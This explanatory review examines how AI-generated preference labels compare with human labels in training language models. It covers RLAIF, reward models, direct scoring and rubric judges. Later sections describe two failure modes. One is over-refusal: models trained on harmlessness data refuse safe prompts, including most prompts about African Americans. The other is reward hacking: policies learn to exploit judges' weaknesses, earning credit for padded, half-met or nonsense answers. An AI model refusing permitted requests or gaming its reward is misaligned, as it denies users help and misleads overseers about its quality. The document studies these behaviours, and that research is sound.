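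The paper also doesn't report how many ratings each percentage is based on, but one of its tests allows a rough estimate. The test compared RLAIF's 71% with the 68% of a policy trained on labels from a smaller labeler. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 7% of the time. This fits about 1,500 ratings per percentage, or three raters for each of 500 sets of answers, but because the percentages are rounded, anything from about 900 to 3,500 would also fit. If 1,500 is right and the test counted every rating separately, it wrongly treated three opinions on the same answers as independent. The real margin of error would then be between 2.5 and 4.4 points.

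The researchers also seem to have measured some comparisons twice. In an experiment on mixing human and AI labels, RLHF beat the SFT model on summaries 74% of the time, compared with 73% in the main test, but the length-corrected rate was 67% instead of 61%. In another experiment, an RLAIF policy trained on labels from the same prompt as the main policy beat the SFT model 67% of the time instead of 71%, and 63% instead of 59% after the correction. Lee and colleagues don't say whether these were the same policies or new training runs. The results shifted by up to 6 points, while RLAIF and RLHF differed by only 2 in the main test.

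The rule against ties also pulls the result towards 50%, because raters who must choose between two nearly identical summaries pick more or less at random. If this happened in 40% of the pairs and RLHF won 55% of the others, its overall win rate would be 53%, and a test of this size would probably miss the difference. The 53% figure is the right one for deciding which policy to use, since users would not notice a difference between near-identical summaries either. But it understates how much the choice of labels matters when it does change the summary.

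The researchers also made two choices after training that could have narrowed the gap. First, they let a language model help pick the final version of each policy. This favors versions that a language model rates highly under both methods, but it might help RLAIF more, because a language model's preferences had already shaped its reward. The selection used validation inputs, so it didn't contaminate the final test. Second, they removed the stray periods and spaces. This may have helped one policy more than the other, but Lee and colleagues don't report how often each produced them. A developer who skipped this step might see lower win rates.

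The length-corrected figures for summaries slightly favour RLHF, by 2 or 3 points, but the results don't establish that RLHF was better. The experiment does rule out a large gap on these two tasks, which was useful to know in 2023, when it was not obvious that AI labels would come close to human ones.

In their ICML slides, Lee and colleagues described RLAIF as on par with RLHF on all three tasks, including harmless dialogue, where their own raters had put it 12 points ahead.

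### Can an answer win and still be worse?

The helpfulness ratings show which answer people liked more, but people can like an answer that is wrong. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found this problem at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They trained a bilingual Chinese and English model with 13 billion parameters on preference labels from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Their method was close to Google's. GPT-3.5 gave its reasoning before its verdict and judged each pair in both orders, though they used proximal policy optimization for the reinforcement learning. About 20 annotators then compared answers to 240 test prompts and chose the better of each pair. They also marked an answer as satisfactory only if it was honest, harmless and actually helpful.

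The trained model won 58% of comparisons with its SFT starting point, but the share of satisfactory answers fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. On open questions it won 85% of the time, although annotators found 95% of the answers satisfactory both before and after training. Li and colleagues read through the cases and concluded that the wins came mostly from adding detail and improving the presentation of answers that were already good enough. In other cases, the extra detail introduced more errors.

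The fall in satisfaction is only 11 prompts out of 240, which could be chance. But after 360 training steps, the model's average score on four automated benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics had also dropped, from 47.3 to 39.4.

The labels explain much of this. GPT-3.5 matched human judgments on 78% of open questions, the same rate as Google's labeler on summaries. It matched them on only 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, which is no better than guessing. It tended to give detailed, well-presented answers higher scores whether or not they were right. When Li and colleagues had the labeler first check mathematics and multiple-choice answers against the known solutions, satisfaction rose to 65.0%, and the model still won 57% of comparisons.

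This concern applies more to Google's results on helpful dialogue than to those on summarization. Raters of summaries had the Reddit post in front of them and could check a summary against it, so a confident mistake was easier to catch than in an answer about the outside world. Most users' questions in dialogue come with no source text, so a rater would have to look things up to notice an error. Google asked raters to rank responses by quality and did not separately count the answers that were wrong.

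Li and colleagues did not train a policy on human labels, so they can't show that human labels would have avoided the problem. Human annotators are also impressed by detail, and nobody seems to have independently repeated Google's experiment with both AI and human labels. Tencent's summarization results are less encouraging than Google's. Tencent's model won only 40% of comparisons, but this is weak evidence because it rests on about 20 prompts.

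Li and colleagues' results also depended on when training stopped. Versions of the same model from early, middle and late in training won 51%, 58% and 54% of comparisons. These differences are larger than any gap between RLAIF and RLHF in Google's tests on summaries and helpful dialogue, so the choice of version could easily have decided which method came out slightly ahead.

According to a statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), many developers still keep some human supervision because a biased or overconfident AI judge can distort what the model learns. Lee and colleagues similarly wrote that for high-stakes uses in medicine, law and employment, carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard for preference labels.

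### Was the harmless model also useful?

RLAIF's clearest win was on harmless dialogue, but the harmless rate counts a reply as a success even if it is useless, so a policy could raise its score by dodging questions. RLHF gave harmful replies to 24% of the prompts. A policy that gave empty replies to half of those prompts and otherwise matched RLHF would score 12 points higher than RLHF, which is RLAIF's entire lead. Google didn't ask anyone to rate these replies for helpfulness, so its results can't rule this out.

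The training data makes it a serious possibility. To build Anthropic's harmless dataset, crowdworkers tried to get a model to say something harmful and then marked which of two replies was worse. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read about 4,200 of the dataset's 42,000 preferred replies, the ones crowdworkers had judged less harmful, and sorted them into three groups.

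| Preferred reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, a repeated question, or a failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful: but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

About four in five of the harmless replies that crowdworkers preferred were harmless only because the model had failed to answer. It was sensible to prefer a confused reply to instructions for a crime, but a reward model trained on these choices can learn to reward confused replies.

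The crowdworkers' prompts also varied in seriousness. Some asked about violent crime and others asked what one might write with alphabet soup, but the dataset gives both the same weight.

To see what a model learns from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained two versions each of three small older models, GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, one on the full dataset and one on only its helpful part. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They tested the models with XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts designed to detect excessive caution. The models trained only on the helpful part refused almost nothing. Those trained on the full dataset refused 44–63% of the unsafe prompts, but also 16–34% of the safe ones.

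When the researchers varied the people mentioned in the safe prompts, the GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the prompts about African Americans and 20% of those with the word "older". Crowdworkers had mentioned some groups mainly in hostile prompts, so the model probably linked those groups' names with harm. Refusals of safe prompts fell for almost all of these groups after the researchers removed every example whose prompt mentioned any of 50 identity terms.

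The audit also has limits. Chehbouni and colleagues judged the replies themselves, with only one person per reply, and another reader might draw the line between "unhelpful" and "acceptable" differently. They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also picks up replies from a model that has failed to understand. Their models were also more exposed to the bad replies than Google's. Before DPO, they fine-tuned each model to reproduce the preferred replies, including the nonsensical ones. Google's policies learned from the dataset's replies only through the reward model, and the divergence penalty kept them close to an instruction-tuned model that could already hold a conversation.

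RLAIF and RLHF used the same pairs, so the dataset's flaws alone don't explain why RLAIF scored higher. The AI labeler may have applied a more consistent standard than the crowdworkers, who each had their own idea of harm. The final raters may have agreed with the labeler more than with the crowdworkers. The labeler may also have rewarded evasion more consistently. Like the crowdworkers, it was told to judge only harm. In its prompt's worked example about embezzlement, the less harmful reply is "I'm afraid that's not how it works, can you explain more?" That reply is unhelpful by the audit's definitions.

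Anthropic had crowdworkers compare its constitutional models for helpfulness as well as harmlessness. The same comparison on Google's three models would have shown whether RLAIF's replies were safer or just contained less useful information.

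## How can less accurate labels train an equally good model?

RLAIF's ties with RLHF are puzzling because the reward models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on AI labels on every task. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out pairs that people had labeled, counting how often each reward model gave the higher score to the answer the annotator preferred.

| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels | How the policies compared |
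|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Tie |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | Tie |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | RLAIF safer |

On helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on AI labels disagreed with the annotators a third more often than the one trained on human labels, yet raters had no clear preference between the two resulting policies. On summaries, the two reward models started from different checkpoints, but this doesn't explain the gap in accuracy, which remained when they started from the same one. The human-label model scored 79.3% and the AI-label model 73.0% when both started from the plain pretrained model, and 78.7% and 74.2% when both started from the SFT model.

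### Do better labels give a better policy?

Google's researchers expected that labels closer to human judgment would produce a better policy. To test this, they trained two RLAIF policies on summarization that differed only in the prompt used to generate the labels. Labels from the basic prompt agreed with human annotators 76.1% of the time, and labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning agreed 78.0% of the time. Raters preferred the policy trained on labels from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length.

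The reward model trained on the basic prompt's labels was more accurate (77.9%) than the one trained on the better labels (74.2%). The same mismatch appears across all of Google's summarization policies. Where a cell has two figures, they come from separate experiments.

| Labels | Reward model accuracy | Win rate against SFT | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 79.3% | 73%, 74% | 61%, 67% |
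| AI, basic prompt | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| AI, detailed prompt with reasoning | 74.2% | 71%, 67% | 59%, 63% |
| AI, smallest labeler | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

The smallest labeler's reward model was 11 points less accurate than the basic prompt's, but its policy did at least as well against the SFT model. Gaps of a few points between experiments mean little, but if reward model accuracy predicted policy quality, the pattern should be clearer.

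The 59% result shows that people could tell the two policies apart, and that reward model accuracy can rank them in the wrong order. It is much weaker evidence that 1.9 points of agreement caused the difference. Google trained one policy per prompt, and reinforcement learning produces a somewhat different policy each time. The detailed prompt also described a good summary, so its labels may have rewarded different qualities, including length. To establish the link, researchers would need several training runs for each of several sets of labels of varying quality. Lee and colleagues also say two policies are too few for a definite conclusion.

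The two accuracy measures may also cover different pairs. Google measured labeler agreement only on pairs where OpenAI's annotators were confident, and doesn't mention such a filter for the pairs that tested the reward models. The basic prompt may have done better on pairs where the annotators were less confident.

### Possible explanations

Lee and colleagues consider the accuracy gap natural because the reward models trained on human labels were trained and tested on the same kind of data. A reward model can learn the annotators' habits and score higher on the test for matching them, even if the final raters have different habits. OpenAI's annotators, for example, had instructions about concision and style that Google's AI labeler lacked. Google could have tested this explanation by asking its final raters to label some of the held-out pairs.

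Random mistakes in the test labels can't be the explanation, because they make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose annotators pick the truly better summary 83% of the time, as the agreement between OpenAI's labelers suggests, and err at random otherwise. A reward model that picks the better summary with probability $q$ then matches the test labels at a rate of

$$0.83\,q + 0.17\,(1-q)$$

For the two summarization reward models, this gives a $q$ of about 94% and 87%. The real gap between them would be almost 8 points instead of 5. The annotators would need to share preferences that the final raters lack.

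AI labels may also make up for their errors by being more consistent. If a labeler flips 25% of its choices at random, an answer that people prefer 90% of the time still wins 70% of its labels. With enough pairs, the reward model learns the right order and only underestimates the gap between the answers. This may be why the smallest labeler's reward model agreed with people more often (66.4%) than the labeler did (62.7%). That labeler often chose an answer because of its position, and a reward model that reads one answer at a time can't learn this bias directly.

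Systematic errors are worse than random ones because more data only reinforces them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the AI's probability of preferring an answer and people's. Both kinds of error count as bias under this definition, but only systematic errors can teach the reward model to rank answers in the wrong order.

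The best evidence for the value of consistency comes from *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles. They trained a reward model on the human labels in Anthropic's dialogue data, then reversed the 25% of labels it disagreed with. They used DPO to train one policy on the original labels and another on the altered ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as judge, preferred the first policy's answers to the SFT model's 51.0% of the time and the second's 55.7%. The altered labels trained a better policy even though they matched the original annotators on only 75% of pairs. On OpenAI's summaries, where the researchers reversed 20% of the labels, the gain was under one percentage point. The judge was a language model, so people might have seen a smaller difference.

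Consistent labels may also be harder for a policy to exploit. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated human feedback with language models as annotators. GPT-4 alone agreed with people 65% of the time, but it was too consistent to behave like human annotators, and the simulation was especially poor at reproducing reward hacking. To imitate human variability, the researchers used 13 simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of the labels at random. A policy trained on one labeler's judgments may therefore improve further before it starts to exploit the reward model, though Google did not compare its policies in this way.

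Soft labels may also help, because reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward model's scores, while accuracy measures only which answer scores higher. A soft label of 99% trains the reward model toward a gap of 4.6 between two answers' scores, against 0.4 for a label of 60%. With human labels, the reward model has to estimate the size of the gap from many other pairs. The reward model trained on AI labels could therefore give more useful scores while ranking pairs less accurately. Google could have tested this by rounding the AI labels to 0% or 100% and retraining, but it reports no such experiment.

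Finally, the reward model may be more or less accurate on the answers it scores during reinforcement learning than on the held-out pairs. Those pairs contain answers by older OpenAI and Anthropic models, while the answers scored during reinforcement learning come from PaLM 2 and change as the policy learns.

Which reward model performs better can depend on the test material. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on sets of 2,000 pairs from OpenAI's summary data, chosen by how much the annotators agreed. Mansoor also worked on Google's RLAIF study. The model trained on a mix of easy and hard pairs was the most accurate on held-out pairs. On news summaries rated by experts, however, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the experts' ratings of factual consistency, compared with 0.75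 for the model trained on the pairs with the most agreement. The model trained on the mixed set did better on coherence and relevance, so a single accuracy figure would not show that the two models had different strengths.

*Tulu 3* (2024), on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, also warns that a reward model's benchmark score need not predict how well reinforcement learning works. Google's raters had already ranked answers from the SFT, RLHF and RLAIF policies, so a better test would have been to check how often each reward model agreed with those rankings.

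### Does the tie hold up in later studies?

The closest thing to an independent repeat of Google's comparison is a side result in *RLTHF*. Xu and colleagues trained policies on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o and on the original human labels for the same pairs. On summaries, the policy trained on GPT-4o labels beat the SFT model 59.2% of the time and the one trained on human labels 59.4%, a tie on 4,000 test prompts. On dialogue, the figures were 49.2% and 51.0%. Neither policy improved on the SFT model there, so that comparison is weak evidence. The study trained 3-billion-parameter policies with DPO instead of reinforcement learning and used a language model as judge.

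The choice of AI labeler seems to matter less than one might expect. The Tülu researchers had five language models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained a policy on each set of labels with DPO. The policies' average scores on 12 benchmarks ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with GPT-4o. This 0.7-point spread is small, but so are the gains from preference training. In a similar experiment, an early Tülu model scored 55.7 before DPO and 57.3 after the best run.

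The same team took the prompts from three public preference datasets, including the human-labeled HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. They generated new answers with a pool of models, had GPT-4o rate them, and found that the new data trained better policies than the original data. Both the answers and the labels changed, so the experiment can't show which mattered. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o ratings used to train the final models cost about $10,000, or roughly 4 cents for each of 271,000 prompts. It also reports that neither the answers nor the labels need to come from a model stronger than the one being trained.

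In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology object that Google compared equal numbers of labels even though the human ones cost far more. They gave human and synthetic data the same budget instead. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote the synthetic conversations and pairs of answers, and the larger Qwen-3-32B chose the better answer by majority over 32 votes. Each synthetic pair cost 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human-labeled pair. They trained three open models, first to copy the preferred answers and then with DPO, and had a language model compare the results with reference answers.

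At budgets up to $1,000, the synthetic data matched or beat every human source on both tasks. At $13,000, enough for 10,000 human-labeled pairs, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models. Human data never caught up on summaries, where 10,000 human-labeled pairs gave Llama 3.1 8B a win rate of 59% and the best synthetic data gave it 72%. Price isn't the whole explanation, because most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first $100, which buys only about 5,000 pairs of summaries.

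But this study, too, changed the answers along with the labels. OpenAI's annotators compared summaries by models from 2020, while the synthetic summaries came from a much newer model. Training on small amounts of the older data even made results worse. Qwen 2.5 7B's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human-labeled pairs.

Sources of human feedback also differed greatly from one another. Training on Stanford Human Preferences, the dataset that Google dropped, made all three models worse. Its labels come from the scores of Reddit comments, which reflect humor and visibility as well as helpfulness.

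### Do human and AI labels work better together?

Google trained one summarization reward model on both kinds of label. The resulting policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for RLHF alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a direct comparison with the RLHF policy, the combined policy won 48% of the time, or 46% after correcting for length. Lee and colleagues don't make clear whether the AI labeled OpenAI's existing pairs or new ones. If it labeled the same pairs, its labels added little where they agreed with the annotators' and weakened the signal where they disagreed.

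Lee and colleagues suggested two other ways to combine the labels. One is to train with AI feedback first, then collect human preferences on the resulting policy's answers and continue with RLHF. The human labels would then cover answers close to those the policy produces. The other is to use far more AI labels than human ones, since they are much cheaper.

Banerjee and colleagues tried something like the second suggestion, with discouraging results. They split $13,000 between human and synthetic data, spending 95–99% of it on human data. On summaries, Llama's win rate with these mixes was 52–56%, below both the 59% from human data alone and the 72% from synthetic data alone. The lower win rates are odd, because the mixes left out very little. At the study's prices, each contained at least 9,500 human-labeled pairs and 6,700 synthetic ones. The models may have learned conflicting styles of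 summary, since they were first trained to copy the preferred answers from both sets.

Xu and colleagues used human labels to replace AI labels that were probably wrong. GPT-4o labeled all the pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on a quarter of them. They then looked for pairs where this model scored the two answers similarly or disagreed with GPT-4o's label, and gave some of those pairs human labels. They trained the next reward model on these corrected pairs, each repeated four times, and on the pairs whose AI labels seemed most likely to be right. After several rounds, they used the latest reward model to relabel the whole dataset for DPO.

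| Labels used for DPO | Win rate against SFT, dialogue | Win rate against SFT, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, random pairs relabeled | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, doubtful pairs relabeled | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, after the reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The method needed human labels for only 6% of the dialogue pairs and 7% of the summary pairs. The summaries required about 6,500 labels, which would cost about $4,400 at Google's estimate of 67 cents each, compared with $62,000 for the full set. The human labels were essential because a reward model can smooth out a labeler's random errors but not its systematic ones. When the researchers repeated the process without human labels, starting from labels by the smaller GPT-4o mini, accuracy on dialogue rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% in five rounds.

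These savings are probably overestimated, because no new annotators took part. The "human" corrections were the existing labels after Xu and colleagues had reversed those a reward model rated unlikely. They also measured accuracy against these altered labels. Real annotators who saw only the most doubtful pairs would probably disagree with one another more often than usual.

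## Can a language model score answers directly, without a reward model?

In Google's standard setup, a reward model trained on the AI labeler's preferences scores all of the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues also tried having the labeler score the policy's answers directly, without a reward model. They call this direct RLAIF, or d-RLAIF.

### Why reward models go stale

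A reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones it was trained on. Developers usually train it on answers from the starting policy, but reinforcement learning changes the policy, so its answers drift away from that data. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". Developers can periodically train a new one on the latest policy's answers, but each round takes time because it needs new answers, new labels and another training run.

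*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this gradual drift from a mismatch that exists before training starts, when the labeled answers come from a different model. Google's reward models also had this second problem, because they had learned from OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers instead of PaLM 2's.

### From ten probabilities to one reward

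The prompt for summaries tells the labeler that it is an expert rater, shows it a Reddit post and one summary, and asks for a score from 1 ("awful") to 10 ("perfect"). The dialogue prompt asks for one score that covers both helpfulness and honesty. As with the preference labels, the researchers read off the probability of each score from 1 to 10, rescaled the ten probabilities to add up to one, and took the weighted mean:

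$$s(y|x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\,|\,y,x)$$

Suppose the labeler gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8. The mean is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. Google then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1. Lee and colleagues don't give the formula, but the simplest choice is linear, $r = 2(s-1)/9 - 1$, which turns 7.1 into about 0.36. That number replaces the reward model's score, and the rest of the training works much as before.

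The mean carries more information than the most likely score. A summary with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 on scores of 6, 7 and 8 would most likely get a 7, but its mean is 6.9. Small differences matter because the policy would have almost nothing to learn from if every decent summary got exactly 7. Some models write 10 as two tokens, the first of which is the same as a score of 1, and Lee and colleagues don't say how they handled this.

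The scoring prompt is much simpler than the best labeling prompt. It doesn't define a good summary, and it doesn't ask for reasoning.

### Results with a small labeler

To save computation, Google used the instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS, which is the same size as the policy, to score answers directly. The fairest comparison is with same-size RLAIF, in which PaLM 2 XS labels pairs of summaries and a reward model is trained on those labels.

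| Comparison | As rated | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct RLAIF against SFT, summaries | 74% | 65% |
| Same-size RLAIF against SFT, summaries | 68% | 59% |
| Direct RLAIF against same-size RLAIF, summaries | 60% | 56% |
| Direct RLAIF against SFT, helpful dialogue | 66% | – |

Direct RLAIF's lead over same-size RLAIF on summaries was statistically significant, both in win rate against the SFT model and head to head. Correcting for length lowers both win rates against the SFT model by 9 points, so longer summaries probably don't explain why direct RLAIF did better. On helpful dialogue, the policy started from the same model that did the labeling, so the result is also a test of self-improvement.

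Lee and colleagues claim in their abstract that direct RLAIF is superior to the standard method, but their evidence is weaker than that. On both summaries and helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF's win rate against the SFT model was 3 points higher than that of standard RLAIF with the much larger PaLM 2 L as labeler. But raters never compared the two policies head to head, and Google's repeated measurements of similar policies sometimes differed by more than 3 points. Raters also didn't compare direct RLAIF with RLHF, which did about as well against the SFT model on summaries. The results do support the claim that a small labeler scoring answers directly did at least as well as a large one used to train a reward model. This is useful because the small labeler takes far less compute to run.

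Google didn't try direct scoring on harmless dialogue, or with PaLM 2 L as the labeler.

### Why did direct scoring do better?

Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons why scoring answers directly might work better. A reward model is trained to copy the labeler's judgments, and the copy can lose information. The reward model can also become outdated during training, as the model being trained produces answers less like those the reward model learned from. Dropping the reward model removes both problems at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

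The reward model trained on XS labels agreed with people slightly more often than XS itself did, which is some evidence against the distillation explanation. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, which may differ in difficulty, but nothing suggests that copying made the judgments worse. Google could have tested the two explanations by having the labeler and the reward model score answers from the beginning and end of training. Disagreement at the beginning would point to distillation, and growing disagreement would point to staleness.

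Lee and colleagues say that the two policies differ only in the reward function, but that function changed in more than one way. The XS labeler had a strong position bias when it compared two summaries, which probably left many of its averaged labels too close to 50% for the reward model to learn much from them. Scoring one summary at a time avoids this bias. That change alone could account for much of the improvement, and it would matter far less with a larger labeler.

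The scale of the rewards may also have helped. Under direct scoring, the rewards for two answers can differ by at most 2 points, and the straight-line formula puts scores of 6 and 8 only 0.44 apart. A reward model has no such limit, and confident labels push its scores much further apart. If Google kept the same divergence penalty for direct RLAIF, it would have held the policy closer to the SFT model and made it less able to exploit mistakes in the scores.

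Guo and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the RLAIF study, ran a cleaner test of the reward model. At each training step, their policy wrote two new answers, PaLM 2 L picked the better one, and the researchers updated the policy with DPO. Human raters compared summaries from four methods and preferred this one 58% of the time, against 6% for RLHF and 3% for RLAIF. Most of the rest were ties. When the researchers replaced the labeler with RLAIF's fixed reward model and changed nothing else, Google's Gemini Pro preferred the new policy to the original in less than 30% of comparisons. So the reward model did make the policy worse, though this test can't separate the effects of distillation and staleness either.

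A weak labeler did not benefit as much. With PaLM 2 L choosing between the answers, the policy beat RLAIF 82% of the time according to Gemini Pro, but with XS it won only 41%. That is hard to reconcile with Google's direct RLAIF, where XS did so well. The difference may arise because Google asked XS for a score, while choosing between two answers exposes it to its position bias again. Gemini Pro's preferences may also differ from those of Google's human raters.

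Direct feedback also lets researchers change what the model is trained to do without collecting new labels or training a new reward model. When Guo and colleagues told the labeler to prefer "very short" helpful answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. Human raters gave the short answers a lower average quality score (3.26 out of 5, down from 4.08), though still slightly above the SFT model's 3.19.

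### What direct scoring costs

A reward model also has to score every answer, so direct scoring costs little extra if the labeler is as small as the reward model. A larger labeler costs more. Suppose the policy writes 940,000 summaries during training and each scoring prompt takes about 450 tokens. The scores would cost about $13,000 at GPT-4's 2023 price, compared with Google's estimate of $5,500 to label the whole set of pairs once. They would cost about $1,100 at GPT-5.4's price in 2026. But the developer has to pay for scoring again in every training run, while a labeled set of pairs can be reused to train any number of reward models.

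Scoring answers directly takes much more compute when the model reasons before each score. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments. The judge was the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, which could use up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning per judgment. The researchers treated the result of training directly on Opus's scores as the best achievable, but considered the method impractical and looked for ways to get close to that result with fewer calls to Opus.

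Absolute scores are also harder to give than comparisons, which is one reason developers ask people to compare answers. A labeler may be generous on one post and strict on the next. The value model can correct for this because it learns what score to expect for each post, but it can't help if the labeler gives good and mediocre summaries of the same post nearly the same score. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the direct scores matched people's choices between two summaries, although they could have measured this on the pairs they used to test their prompts.

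### From a single score to a rubric

Later researchers have mostly tried to give the judge more guidance. In 2025, many developers were training models on problems such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and supply the reward. For open-ended questions, a common substitute was a language model that scored answers against a list of criteria, or rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics as useful for checkable problems too, because checking only the final answer ignores the quality of the reasoning.

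Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested the idea at the data company Scale AI. They used stronger models to write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. In one version, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

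$c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is its weight, from 0.3 for an optional criterion to 1.0 for an essential one. An answer that meets two essential criteria and avoids a pitfall (0.9) but misses an important point (0.7) scores 2.9 out of 3.6, or 0.81. Another version, in which the judge reads the rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10, did better overall.

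One baseline, a plain score from 1 to 10 with no rubric, was very close to direct RLAIF. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and rewards each one according to how it compares with the others. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

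| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain 1–10 score | 23.9% |
| 1–10 score against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The plain score was the weakest form of AI reward, and showing the judge a reference answer closed most of the gap. But the test, HealthBench, favored rubrics because it grades answers by a list of criteria, much like the rewards used to train the rubric policies. In the main experiments, the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged answers in both training and testing, so any habit it wrongly rewarded in training would also have raised the test score.

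### Can the policy fool the judge?

A language model used as the judge doesn't go stale in the way a reward model does, because its knowledge doesn't come from one small set of old answers. But it stays the same while the policy changes, so the policy can still learn its weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's score for an answer into three parts:

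$$J = r_{true} + B + \epsilon$$

$r_{true}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking means that the average of $B$ grows during training. A constant bias does no harm by itself, because adding a point to every answer doesn't change the ranking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore compared the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge every 20 steps, and counted a widening gap as hacking.

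Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a policy's progress is hacking. The team works at Scale AI and includes Gunjal. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the results as a panel. The researchers looked only at criteria that the policy had just begun to meet, according to its training judge, and calculated the share that the panel rejected:

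$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

Here $N_{i,k}$ is 1 if the training judge counts criterion $k$ of question $i$ as met now but did not 25 steps earlier, $J_{i,k}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and $w_{i,k}$ is its weight. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share of the policy's newly earned credit that came from criteria all three stronger models considered unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The GPT-4o-mini experiment gave the same pattern with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

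The judge mostly erred by giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, implied a point without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. These errors hurt the trained policy's HealthBench scores. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues note that cheaper judges remain common partly because the stronger one costs much more to run.

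Training with a better judge still made the answers worse in some ways. On medical questions, the panel preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model on 86% of prompts when it judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78%. On a 7-point scale, the trained policy had gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for including something, so the policy learned to include more. No people rated these answers, and they might have minded the extra length less than the panel did, but the drop in factual correctness is harder to excuse.

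This makes Google's plain score look better than it does in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A rubric is easier to apply, but a vague question about overall quality at least lets the judge take points off for padding or errors that the rubric's writer didn't think to list.

A flaw in a judge matters only if the policy finds it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that check mathematics answers against a reference and sometimes accept nonsense, such as a single "{". For each kind of nonsense, they multiplied how often the starting policy writes it by how often the judge accepts it. In all 12 of the main runs where hacking occurred, the policy first exploited the kind with the highest product. Ranking by the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploit in only 6 of those runs. Hacking occurred only on hard problems, where few genuine answers earn a reward,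 so nonsense that the judge accepts stands out.

These runs used a small policy, and the researchers had to fine-tune it to write nonsense because the original model almost never did. Without that fine-tuning, no hacking appeared within 300 steps. If the same holds for summaries, a policy would most likely exploit a habit that the SFT model already has and the labeler likes, such as writing a little more than necessary. Google's human raters would have noticed if direct RLAIF had collapsed into nonsense, but they could have missed a mild preference for length or confident wording.

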